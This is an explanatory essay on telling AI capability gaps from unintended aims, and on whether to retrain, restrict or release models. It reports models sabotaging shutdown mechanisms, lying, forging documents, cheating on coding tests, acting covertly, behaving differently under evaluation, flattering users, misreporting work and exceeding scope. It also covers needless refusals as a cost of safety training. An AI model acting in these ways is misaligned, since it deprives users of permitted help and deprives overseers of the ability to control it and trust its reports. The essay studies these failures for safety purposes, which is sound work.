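Suppose 200 replies to the misspelt question in capitals include 40 dangerous doses, and 200 replies to the same question in a plain sentence include none. That points to a gap, because chance decides which 40 replies fail but doesn't explain the difference between the wordings. The tester should next try other misspelt drug names. An unintended aim would leave different evidence. If the assistant overstated doses, talked customers out of cheaper brands and failed to mention a recall, those failures might look unrelated until somebody noticed that they all increased sales.

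How far a result should change the tester's mind depends on how strongly the explanations disagree about it. Suppose the tester is 90% confident in a gap and gives an unintended aim 10%. The tester also thinks that restating the request would remove the failure 95% of the time if it came from a gap, but only 30% of the time if it came from an aim. If the failure disappears, the probability of an unintended aim is

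(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.034

or about 3%. If the failure persists, the probability rises to about 61%. A model that hid its aim whenever it recognised a test might behave well on the restated prompt 95% of the time too. The tester would then still be at 10% and would have learned nothing.

#### A dispute about shutdown

Restating a request can do more than clear up confusion. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports over 100,000 trials in which thirteen models worked on a simple task in an environment with a shutdown mechanism. Several, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the mechanism to finish the task. How often they did so depended partly on how clearly and strongly the prompt told them to allow shutdown. They also obeyed that instruction less often when it was in the system prompt than in the user's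 message, which surprised the researchers.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning in an environment of this kind and found a misguided effort to complete what the model took to be its main goal. When the prompt stated plainly that allowing shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting. This looks like a gap, and it is good evidence against a drive to survive that overrides instructions.

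A commenter in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, a discussion of the result, preferred another explanation, that the model recognises that staying switched on is useful for many goals but doesn't treat this as a strong enough reason to override an explicit order. An explicit order would end the resistance under either explanation, so the experiment can't show which is right. Researchers on both sides of the wider dispute think something like a drive to complete the task explains much of the behaviour. Such a drive is a narrow unintended aim, and it could still cause harm where nobody has thought to write the clarifying sentence.

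### An agent that pursued the wrong goal

Researchers can identify an unintended aim much more clearly in a simple video game. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, in which a character gets past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

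They call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its abilities in new surroundings but pursues something other than what earned the reward. An agent that got stuck or ran into enemies would have shown a failure of capability instead. The formal definition requires a low reward and also that, on average over the paths τ the agent takes,

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

The left side is the probability that an agent pursuing a goal would follow the path, averaged over many possible goals. The right side is the probability that a mechanism with no goal would follow it.

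The same reasoning can indicate which goal the agent has. Suppose "get the coin" and "reach the end" seem equally plausible at first. Both goals lead to the same path on a training level, so watching the agent complete a million such levels leaves the odds at 1 to 1. On a level with the coin in the middle, the probability of running past it might be 0.9 under "reach the end" and 0.01 under "get the coin". If the agent runs past the coin on one such level, the odds become 90 to 1 in favor of "reach the end".

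Even an unusual test can mislead a tester who looks only at the score. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of the changed levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports a more informative check, which also scores agents on the substitute goal. Agents that did badly on the intended goal were still skilled enough to pursue the substitute.

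The coin failure was easy to fix. When 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent pursued the coin much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication by researchers at DeepMind, found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere.

Other agents were harder to correct. One agent, trained in a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner, kept using location as a guide until its training was changed to place the cheese over quite a large area. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow line, later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, although nothing in its training had shown whether colour or shape mattered.

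### The argument that odd behaviour reveals the wrong aims

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply similar reasoning to language models in online supplements to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* contrasts an AI that deeply wants to help with one whose stranger drives happen to coincide with helpfulness under typical conditions. Both would behave well in ordinary use, so people have to look at edge cases to tell them apart.

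Yudkowsky and Soares find the edge cases worrying. In tests, an early version of Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals and forged legal documents. A user caught Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks, and reported that it apologised and then cheated again in places that were harder to spot. ChatGPT fed some users' delusions in long conversations, even though it could explain when asked that this was harmful. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as early evidence that an AI can know what friendly behaviour is without acting on it.

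*If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?* extends the argument to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. A more capable AI has more options, including technologies it invents, so it is constantly in situations unlike its training. The piece compares this with food, since most of what people can eat today is extreme by their distant ancestors' standards. If practically every choice is extreme for a superintelligence, one that misbehaves only in extreme cases will misbehave nearly all the time.

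They add that the best solution to a problem tends to lie at an extreme, and quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observes that a system optimising an objective that depends on only some of the variables will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose a warehouse agent divides 100 staff hours between packing and safety inspections, and scores 20 points for each hour of packing. The highest-scoring plan is 100 hours of packing and no inspections. If the developer also awards 15 points for each hour of inspections, that plan still scores highest. If the developer awards 25 points instead, the highest-scoring plan changes to 100 hours of inspections and no packing.

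The score and the limits are all linear, so this is a linear programming problem. If the range of plans in such a problem is bounded, a theorem guarantees that at least one of the best plans lies at a corner of that range. Yudkowsky and Soares say that something similar tends to hold more generally, but there are exceptions. If the score were √(packing hours) + √(inspection hours), each extra hour would add less than the one before, and the best plan would be 50 hours of each. The neglected variable must also affect what the system is maximising. Repainting the walls doesn't raise the warehouse agent's score, so maximising the score doesn't push their colour to an extreme.

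The inference from odd behaviour to aims is weaker, because the examples probably have different causes. Yudkowsky and Soares's list includes Grok's antisemitic posts, which xAI traced to a few lines of standing instructions. The repeated cheating fits an aim better, because it continued after a plain correction. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that ChatGPT may temporarily lose access to what it knows during a long conversation, which would be a gap rather than an aim. They also call language models noisy evidence and warn against assuming that lessons from them will transfer to superintelligence. We also can't tell from a list of alarming cases how common such behaviour is. Anthropic reported that extreme actions were rare and hard to elicit in the final version of Claude Opus 4, though more common than in earlier models.

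### The argument that alignment is easier than this

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training with natural selection, which favoured people who passed on their genes yet produced people who invented birth control. Critics answer that evolution shaped genes, which set up a learning process, and that each person then learned from their own surroundings. Ancient and modern people are therefore different learners with different training. A model in use is a single trained system that meets new inputs, so its behaviour should change less. Training also acts directly on a model's behaviour, and a developer can stop rewarding bad actions. But this works only for actions the developer can recognise as bad, and developers often train with a learned reward whose exact effects nobody knows.

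Another reply is that the strangest prompts mostly come from users, and models don't generally steer ordinary conversations towards inputs that would defeat their safeguards. Extreme pain or exhaustion could make almost anyone act badly, yet we don't conclude that everyone has bad values, partly because people try to avoid such conditions. On this view, a well-behaved model needn't withstand every possible input as long as it tends to avoid the ones that would corrupt it.

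This is a good answer to the claim that every successful attack on a model's safeguards proves the model has a bad aim. It answers the argument about capability less well, because an agent's own actions can lead it into unfamiliar situations without any hostile user.

By late 2025, some people who had followed the research argued that alignment was happening more or less by default. They observed that it was hard to make models dishonest by prompting alone, and that well-known tests of dishonesty often included hints that the user wanted it. In the insider-trading scenario, for example, a colleague tells the AI trader that everyone is counting on it. Standing instructions that strongly discouraged the misconduct nearly eliminated it. Models' written reasoning also seemed mostly honest and contained no plans to seize power.

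The strongest evidence against this view came from coding. Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on 35% of a set of impossible coding tasks even when the prompt included instructions to report such tasks and not to hard-code the expected answers. A misunderstanding can't easily explain cheating after such plain instructions. A narrow aim, such as making the tests pass, explains it better than general malice does.

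### Whether anyone could have predicted the failure

The writer Zack Davis presents this disagreement as a series of fictional dialogues between Simplicia, who thinks present methods might work, and Doomimir, who is sure they won't. In *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* (2023), they discuss models that have only been pretrained and sometimes repeat one phrase over and over. Simplicia points out that such a model has lost its competence along with its good behaviour, so it isn't skilfully pursuing a bad goal. Doomimir answers that nobody knows what is happening inside the network. He compares a language model to a captured alien whom a director has forced to act in a play. Even if her character is obedient, the director can't infer from that what she plans to do after the show.

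In the dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), Simplicia argues that training can produce the intended behavior. Her best evidence is a small network that learned modular addition, the kind of arithmetic people do on a clock face. The network trained on 80% of the possible problems and then solved the rest, although many other functions would have fitted the same training data. Doomimir accepts this result but denies that it will extend to goodness, because messier tasks have no unique solution.

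Simplicia also finds the coin failure unsurprising, because going right and getting the coin amounted to the same thing in training. She adds that a few randomised levels fixed it. Doomimir asks whether she could have predicted that specific failure. With very powerful systems, he says, "you do have to call it in advance", and he expects to find thousands of similar mismatches inside language models. Simplicia replies that the mismatches must still show up in behaviour under some conditions. Doomimir doubts that those conditions will always be safe to test, and gives the example of a con man who may repay a $5 loan only because he hopes to get a bigger one.

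The history of these experiments partly supports both characters. People had predicted this kind of failure, since researchers had proposed both the maze with cheese in one corner and a game about keys and chests before Langosco and colleagues built them. In the chest game, only opening chests earned a reward, but an agent trained where keys were scarce later went out of its way to collect more keys than it needed.

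However, each game had only one fairly obvious misleading clue, and the maze agent still surprised the researchers by heading for the corner when the corner was no longer a reliable guide. The easy fix for the coin also depended on knowing what to vary. A language model learns from a huge range of text, and nobody has a list of the features that happened to coincide with good behaviour in its training.

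Simplicia and Doomimir also disagree about how much harm human raters do when they reward the wrong replies. Simplicia cites a network that learned to recognise handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one. It worked as long as the correct label was slightly more common than the most common wrong one. This suggests that random rating mistakes may do little harm, but the result doesn't apply if most raters prefer the same confident falsehood, because the most common label is then wrong.

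### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A model that fails may have no consistent aim. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed in 2023 that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He concluded that a very capable AI was more likely to be a "hot mess" than to pursue the wrong goal single-mindedly.

To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein collected a list of 60 animals and other organisms, well-known people, organisations and AI models. Five people ranked them by intelligence and six others by coherence. Within each category, entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The participants disagreed widely about coherence, and he calls the survey a pilot experiment.

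He also warns that a less coherent agent can be more effective if its raw ability grows fast enough. For example, if its ability rises from 10 to 100 while the share it applies coherently falls from 80% to 40%, its effective ability still rises from 8 to 40. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* adds that a suitable prompt can make a language model act like a more goal-directed character, so a model that is incoherent on average may be more coherent on some prompts.

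Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured consistency directly, in research for a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 4 tablets. A model that always says 5 has a bias of 1 and a variance of 0. A model that says 3 half the time and 5 the other half has a bias of 0 and a variance of 1. Both have an average squared error of 1. The researchers' main measure, "error-incoherence", is variance divided by error. It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

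For most questions, they collected at least 30 replies from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Newer models have since replaced all of these. The tasks included exam questions, multiple-choice questions about AI risk, and software repairs, where the error depended on how many automated checks the code failed. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula designed for probabilities.

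#### Length, difficulty and size

The clearest result was that, on every task, variance accounted for a larger share of the error when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter replies to the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer replies were about as accurate but less consistent. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency. The effect may come from the questions and not from the models, because a long argument can make more of the answer options look plausible than a short one can.

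Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate. As model size increased, variance made up a smaller share of the remaining errors on easy questions, but its share stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy.

The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, so in effect they learned the goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

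Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the inconsistency in most cases. Averaging several answers helped more. Averaging E answers divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. If a model's squared bias and variance are both 1, averaging ten answers reduces the error from 2 to 1.1 and the share due to variance from 50% to about 9%. An agent usually can't do this with actions such as deleting a file, which can't be repeated and averaged.

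#### Objections to the measure

Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the coherent pursuit of goals that nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), RobertM, who writes on the forum LessWrong, objects that the measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 makes almost no errors, but nearly all of that error counts as incoherent. A broken model that always gives the same answer counts as highly coherent. He also argues that in most of the experiments, coherence stayed the same or improved as models got larger.

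In a reply, the researchers' side accepted that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment. They suggested the more precise name "cross-sample error-consistency" and acknowledged that the study had not covered other relevant kinds of coherence, such as whether a model's errors within a single transcript are related.

Hägele and colleagues also expect inconsistency on theoretical grounds, because systems that optimise a fixed goal make up a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems of the same general type. RobertM counters that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English. Developers produced those anyway, because training doesn't pick systems at random.

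*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) proposes a way to find the cause of the inconsistency. An agent may lose track of something it read much earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or understand the situation and still choose badly. A tester could repeat the relevant information just before the decision and give the agent an explicit way to ask for more. Failures that persisted after both changes would be the most likely to come from wrong values. The post predicts that most failures come from losing track of earlier information, but reports no experiment.

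### Why inconsistency would not make a model safe

Even if further research confirms that capable models mostly fail inconsistently, a dangerous dose harms a customer just as much when the assistant would have given the right one on the next try. The share of error due to variance also doesn't show how large the total error is. A model with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 9 is less coherent by this measure than a model with 1 for both. It has the same amount of consistent error and five times the total error.

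The measure can also fail to detect a consistent aim. For open-ended safety questions, the researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how much those numbers varied between answers. Ten different plans for avoiding shutdown could vary a great deal even though they all had the same goal.

The researchers mainly used tasks with known right answers, and they believe that training had not rewarded the wrong thing to any meaningful extent. They worry that if developers do train for the wrong thing, consistent error will come to dominate as models improve. A plausible example is a coding agent that is rewarded for passing tests, whether or not its code works.

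One advantage of inconsistency is that repeated attempts can remove errors that vary from one try to the next, as the majority votes on arithmetic problems showed.

### What experiments can settle now

Testers can already investigate whether a particular odd behavior reflects an aim. If they suspect that a coding agent aims to pass tests above all else, they could write 50 new situations in which passing conflicts with something else, such as reporting honestly or leaving a colleague's files alone, and record a prediction for each before running it. Predictions that held across tasks that looked nothing alike would be good evidence of an aim. Existing results are better evidence that models have narrow aims, such as finishing a task or passing a check, than that they are generally hostile.

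Researchers could also take up Doomimir's challenge on a small scale by publishing forecasts, before they train a model, of what it will learn from its training data. Accurate forecasts would show that people can predict some failures. Doomimir could still object that the failures that matter are the ones nobody thought of.

The claim that more options lead to more extreme choices is partly testable too. Researchers could give the same agent 5 possible actions, then 50, then 5,000, and measure how often it sacrifices something left out of its instructions. They could also vary how long it searches for a plan. A steady rise in these sacrifices would support Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning about capability, and no rise would count against it, at least over the range tested.

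Nobody can yet observe how a superintelligence would use options that no human has imagined, or rule out a model like the one Arvan describes, which gives truthful answers only until it gains power. Researchers can train a model to hide an aim and check whether their methods find it, but a method that finds planted aims may miss one that arose by itself. Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence that a superintelligence would go wrong therefore rests largely on theory and analogy, as does the hope that the good behaviour of today's models will carry over to it. A hospital choosing an agent for its records can make progress without settling that question, by testing whether the agent's failures stop when its instructions are clear.

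## Deciding whether to retrain, restrict or release

A tester who has found a failure, or has found none but doubts the result, can ask the developer to retrain the model, restrict what it can do, or release it as it is. Retraining could remove a failure from every copy of the model at once. But it may remove only the failures already found, and it often makes a model refuse harmless requests.

### Training on the failures people find

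In adversarial training, people or programs search for inputs that make a model fail, and the developer trains the model on them. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried this on a filter that had to block any sentence from a story generator in which a character gets hurt. They attacked the filter in three rounds, retraining it after each. First, contractors wrote about 1,500 training examples by hand. A language model then paraphrased these into about 12,500 more. Finally, contractors made about 4,900 with a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the filter and suggested replacements.

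The retrained filter was harder to fool. The time a contractor needed to find a failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. That improvement is small for a high-stakes use. At one failure every 26 minutes, 100 people working eight-hour days would still find about 1,800 a day. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they also found more blatant failures than the contractors had, so the times partly depend on who was searching.

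An ordinary test showed no improvement. Among 100,033 new examples, 2,447 contained injuries, and every version of the filter missed two or three of them. Two misses in 2,447 are consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so this test could hardly have detected even a large gain.

Most sentences that got past the final filter also got past the earlier versions, which suggests that retraining left old weaknesses in place and created few new ones. The filter also blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences. Readers barely noticed, because the generator could offer another sentence, but a customer has no substitute when the pharmacy assistant refuses to answer a question.

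### Training for the same reply to altered prompts

Adversarial training requires somebody to supply the right answer to each prompt the model fails on, whereas consistency training uses the model's own answers. If a model replies well to a plain request but badly to an altered version, the developer trains it to respond to the altered version as it does to the plain one.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two versions of this at Google DeepMind. In the first, which Chua and colleagues had devised, the developer records the model's reply to the plain prompt and trains the model to give the same reply to the altered one. The second version works on the model's internal state and tries to minimise

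loss = average of ‖h(altered) − h₀(plain)‖²

Here h is the state that the model being trained computes for a token of the altered prompt, and h₀ is the state that the original model computed for the same token of the plain prompt. The average covers every layer and the tokens that both prompts end with. Liu and Chu found that models move the states of equivalent prompts apart, and this training pushes them back together.

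Both versions reduced sycophancy in Gemma 3 27B. When the user said they preferred a wrong answer, the model resisted the suggestion 67.8% of the time before training and about 80% afterwards, and its accuracy on unaltered questions didn't fall. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted 86.0% of the time before training and at most 89.2% afterwards.

The effect on harmful requests was much larger. Irpan and colleagues altered these requests in ways meant to get round safeguards. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, each averaged over two test sets, were:

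| Training | Altered harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| Same reply | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Same internal state | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Safe replies written by an older model | 12.6% | 85.1% |

The harmless requests were chosen because they looked harmful, so the model would refuse fewer than a quarter of everyday questions. The test also included only 191 harmless requests. Still, the same-reply method made the model safer but clearly made it refuse more harmless requests, and the last row shows that ordinary training on another model's replies came fairly close. Old replies did much more damage in the sycophancy experiment, where they came from the far weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo and cut Gemini's accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%.

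The test mixed alterations used in training with new ones, so the averages don't show how much of the improvement carried over to new alterations.

#### When the plain reply is already bad

Irpan and colleagues trained only on cases where the model's reply to the plain prompt was safe. Without that filter, consistency training can make a model reliably worse. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven methods at Britain's AI Security Institute on 108 open models, each deliberately trained to have a particular fault. Training models to keep the same internal state across versions of a prompt cut cheating on tasks by an average of 55 percentage points but raised sycophancy by 19. Training them to give the same reply cut cheating by 49 points and raised sycophancy by 10, though that rise in sycophancy could be due to chance.

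The models in this experiment already flattered users on plain prompts, so the training copied the flattery to the altered ones. Cheating was less stable. It took many forms, and pressure to be consistent tended to remove it.

Some other consistency methods have the model write several replies and then train it on the one that scores highest, for example the one it is most confident in. Africa and Mani prove that this amplifies a fault if faulty replies tend to score higher, and suppresses it if they tend to score lower. Suppose 30% of a model's replies flatter the user. The best of three replies will be flattering 66% of the time if flattery always scores higher, and 3% of the time if it always scores lower. But in the experiments, scores were only weakly related to misbehaviour, so selection explains only part of the results. Training on the model's own replies changed its behaviour even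 when there was only one reply to choose from.

These faults were artificial, and consistency training barely increased sycophancy in Llama models that had already been through ordinary post-training. But in a separate test of harmful requests, harmful replies rose slightly in 489 of 494 runs. Africa and Mani advise developers to search for failures again after consistency training, including kinds that the training didn't target.

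*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports two cases in which retraining changed a behaviour it hadn't targeted. Gemma 3 27B tends to produce distressed-sounding replies when a user keeps rejecting its work. Training it to stay calm cut its average frustration score from 4.50 to 0.54 on a ten-point scale, but raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 49% to 87%. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request. Training on altered harmful requests more than halved sycophancy but left harmful replies at 51%. Irpan and colleagues had used the same kind of training on the same model and cut harmful replies from 76.4% to 11.0%, so the details of the data and the test evidently matter a great deal.

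### Training a model to reason from written rules

Consistency training can't teach a good reply that the model never gives. Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues introduced at OpenAI, tries to teach the rules themselves. As *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes it, a strong reasoning model receives a request and the relevant safety rules, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. The developer trains another model, or the same one, to produce that reasoning and answer from the request alone, so it has to recall the rule and work out how it applies. The developer then trains the model further with reinforcement learning. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) calls the original results on safety tests convincing.

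A rule can cover situations that no training example describes. "Do not help to conceal a danger from the people it threatens" applies to the warehouse agent that finds falsified safety records, even if its training never mentioned warehouses. This is a good reason to expect the method to carry over better than training on examples of refusals. But the model may still apply the rule incorrectly, and Millière doubts that training models to reason has taught them to resolve conflicts between norms.

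In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research tested whether safety training carries over to tasks unlike its examples. They taught the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini rules against covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from the user. The training also affected behavior on the new tasks, where o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

Evaluation awareness makes it harder to tell what o3 learned from the training, because models that recognised a test were less likely to act covertly in it. The training might have taught o3 only to recognise tests. If o3 had recognised none before and behaved perfectly whenever it recognised one, it would now need to recognise 97% of them for its rate of covert action to fall from 13% to 0.4%. Those assumptions are extreme, and the training probably improved o3's behaviour as well. But GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all conventional tests when asked,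 so a developer can't rule out this explanation for newer models. Repeating the measurement on replayed real work would give better evidence than using another set of invented scenarios.

### Checking that the fix goes beyond the tested wordings

The prompts that exposed a failure are the weakest test of whether retraining fixed it, since the model has just trained on them. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) measured how well training a model to be less sensitive to wording carries over to new kinds of data. They trained four open models on 48 datasets, usually with several wordings of each task, and tested them on 11 datasets of kinds not included in the training.

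Varied wordings helped. The best simple method raised Llama 3.2 1B's score on the worst wording from 0.210 to 0.363, where 1 is a perfect match with the expected answer. But after every method, the gap between the best and worst wordings was still 40% to 57% of the models' performance. One method penalised a model for answering differently when a question was reworded. It brought the Llama models' answers closer together than any other method on the training tasks, but this advantage disappeared on new tasks, so a developer who tested only on the training tasks would have thought it worked. The models had at most 8 billion parameters and mostly gave short answers, so the gap may be a different size in a large assistant.

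Narrow training sometimes carries over well to other wordings. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports training 12 models to draw random numbers from a distribution described in the prompt, always with the same template. The researchers then reformatted the description, added an irrelevant sentence or turned the request into a question. Every trained model did better on its worst wording than its untrained version did on its best. These were mild changes to a task with no safety rule in it, but a tester can easily run the same kind of rewording test on a model before and after retraining.

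The pharmacy could extend this check outwards from the failure it found. Suppose the developer retrains the assistant on misspelt questions in capitals about ten painkillers. These invented failure rates show two possible results:

| Test prompts | Before | After a narrow fix | After a broader fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| The questions used in training | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| New misspellings of the same ten names | 20% | 2% | 0% |
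| Misspelt names of other painkillers | 20% | 18% | 1% |
| Garbled transcripts of dictated questions | 50% | 50% | 10% |

The first row has too few replies to distinguish the two results, and the second has barely enough. With 200 replies to each kind of prompt, as in the third row, the results are easy to tell apart. The pharmacy should also repeat its tests for unrelated failures, given what happened to Gemma when it was trained to stay calm.

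The developer must not have access to the test prompts until retraining is finished. Developers usually train several versions and keep the best, so a clean result can mislead if they used the test prompts to choose. Suppose each of 20 versions fails on average once in 1,000 prompts. Any one version has only a 5% chance of passing 3,000 prompts without a failure, but if the versions' results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 will pass. That version's clean score would be due to luck, because it fails as often as the others. The developer can avoid this problem by choosing a version on one set of prompts and testing it once on another.

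### What retraining costs in needless refusals

A model could pass every safety test in the table by refusing to answer. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a similar case. Training Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests cut unsafe replies across a broader range of subjects from 26.3% to 0.1%. The training would look like a success from that result alone, but refusals also rose from 2% to 74% on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words.

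Models with higher safety scores also tend to refuse more requests needlessly. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites earlier work that found a rank correlation of 0.89 between the two across 32 leading models. This is why *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measures both harmful compliance and needless refusal on the same models. Testing with harmless prompts doesn't reveal every kind of needless refusal. *Blind Refusal* examines requests for help in getting round unjust or absurd rules, which models tend to refuse because they involve breaking rules, although a thoughtful person might help.

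According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), safety training teaches a model to associate refusal with surface features that harmful and harmless requests share. A model trained to refuse questions about killing people may therefore refuse one about killing a computer process. The paper proposes training on harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones. In one test, this kept most of the safety gain (harmful replies fell from 84.6% to 9.7%), and needless refusals stayed well below their usual level. When the harmless examples were less similar, the model answered fewer harmful requests but refused more harmless ones.

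Written instructions can reduce a model's usefulness less than retraining does if they are specific. *SkillShield* (2026) gave coding agents security rules in their standing instructions and then 731 harmless software tasks. Rules written in advance, which usually named particular dangerous commands, made the agents refuse 0.11% to 0.14% of the tasks on average. Broader principles drawn from past failures sometimes led to far more refusals. One set made a Qwen3 agent refuse 16.3% of the tasks, compared with 0.27% under the specific rules. The experiment counted refusals but didn't check whether the agents finished the work, so the total loss of usefulness could be larger.

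### One decision for two uses

Suppose a company offers a chat assistant that suggests recipes and films. It replays a million turns of real conversation and finds 20 bad replies, such as a rude remark or a film that doesn't exist. At 50 million turns a day, the company should expect about 1,000 bad replies a day, though sampling error alone means the number could be anywhere from about 600 to 1,500.

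The assistant gives a thousand bad replies a day, but users can ignore them or ask again. Because the stakes are low, the average failure rate is the right standard, and the company has measured it well enough to release the assistant. Retraining first might do harm. If it removed every bad reply but made the model needlessly refuse 0.5% of turns, users would get 250,000 refusals a day instead of 1,000 bad replies.

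The company still has to notice if the rate changes. If it grades a random 100,000 turns a day, it should find about 14 failures a week. If the rate tripled, it would find about 42, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The company could then withdraw the latest update or retrain the model.

The test can't show that every failure will be mild. With no severe failure in a million turns, the rule of three still allows a rate of up to 3 in a million, or 150 a day. The company's confidence has to come from how the assistant is used, because a film recommendation can do little irreversible harm. If people start asking the assistant which mushrooms are safe to eat, the test no longer justifies the same decision.

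Suppose a hospital wants an agent that tidies its patient records and can delete them. The agent makes no wrong deletions in 3,000 realistic test runs. By the rule of three, its failure rate could still be 1 in 1,000. The hospital plans 10,000 runs a day, so that rate would mean ten wrong deletions a day. The true number may be zero, but the hospital can't know that from the test.

If each wrong deletion is irreversible, the hospital might want the chance of even one in a year to stay below 1%. There would be 3.65 million runs in the year, so the failure rate p has to satisfy

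1 − (1 − p)^3,650,000 < 0.01

This gives a rate of about 2.7 in a billion. Showing with 95% confidence that the model's failure rate is no higher than that takes about 1.1 billion runs without a failure (3 divided by the rate). At 10,000 runs a day, the test would last about 300 years. Retraining doesn't shorten the test, because the hospital would have to start counting again with the new version.

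Testing can therefore support the release of the recipe assistant but not of this agent. The hospital can still use the agent if it changes what happens when the agent fails. It might allow deletion only in the 1 run in 100 that needs it, require a person to approve each deletion, and keep deleted records recoverable. Starting from the worst rate that the test allows, the expected number of permanent losses falls as follows:

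| Safeguard added | Assumed weakness | Permanent losses per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 3,650 |
| Deletion allowed in 1 run in 100 | None | 36.5 |
| Human approval | Misses 1 wrong deletion in 100 | 0.365 |
| Recoverable copies | Recovery fails 1 time in 1,000 | 0.0004 |

With all three, the chance of a permanent loss in a year is about 0.04%, well below the hospital's limit. The hospital can also check each assumption with a few thousand tests of the safeguards, instead of a billion tests of the agent. If staff catch all 300 wrong deletions planted among the requests, the rule of three supports the figure for human approval. Similarly, 3,000 recoveries without a failure would support the figure for the copies.

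The calculation holds only if all 3,000 original test runs involved deletion and the safeguards fail independently. If only 1 in 100 runs involved deletion, the hospital has tested it just 30 times, and the failure rate in such runs could be almost 10%. The safeguards won't fail independently if the agent can reach the recovery copies, or if the approval screen shows only the agent's own account of what it is about to delete. The screen should list the actual records.

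Narrowing the permissions also makes human approval more realistic. Hospital staff could read 100 requests a day carefully, but if they had to approve 10,000, they would soon approve them without reading them. Some harm can't be undone by restoring a backup. If the agent could email records outside the hospital, nobody could get them back, so the hospital would do better to give it no way to send them.

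### What OpenAI and Anthropic decided

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

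The model had improved in other ways. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, Jain said it was less likely to give up when a task became hard. OpenAI evidently set separate minimum standards for honesty and for staying in scope, and didn't let progress on one behaviour make up for a decline in another. These still look like standards for average behaviour over a set of tests, since the concern was that the new model deceived people more than its predecessor did, and nobody suggested that the predecessor never deceived anyone.

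Comparing a model with its predecessor is a sensible minimum, but it can be too weak a test for a model meant to work with less supervision. If a new agent misreports its work half as often per task, but people give it three times as many unsupervised tasks, the number of false reports rises by 50%.

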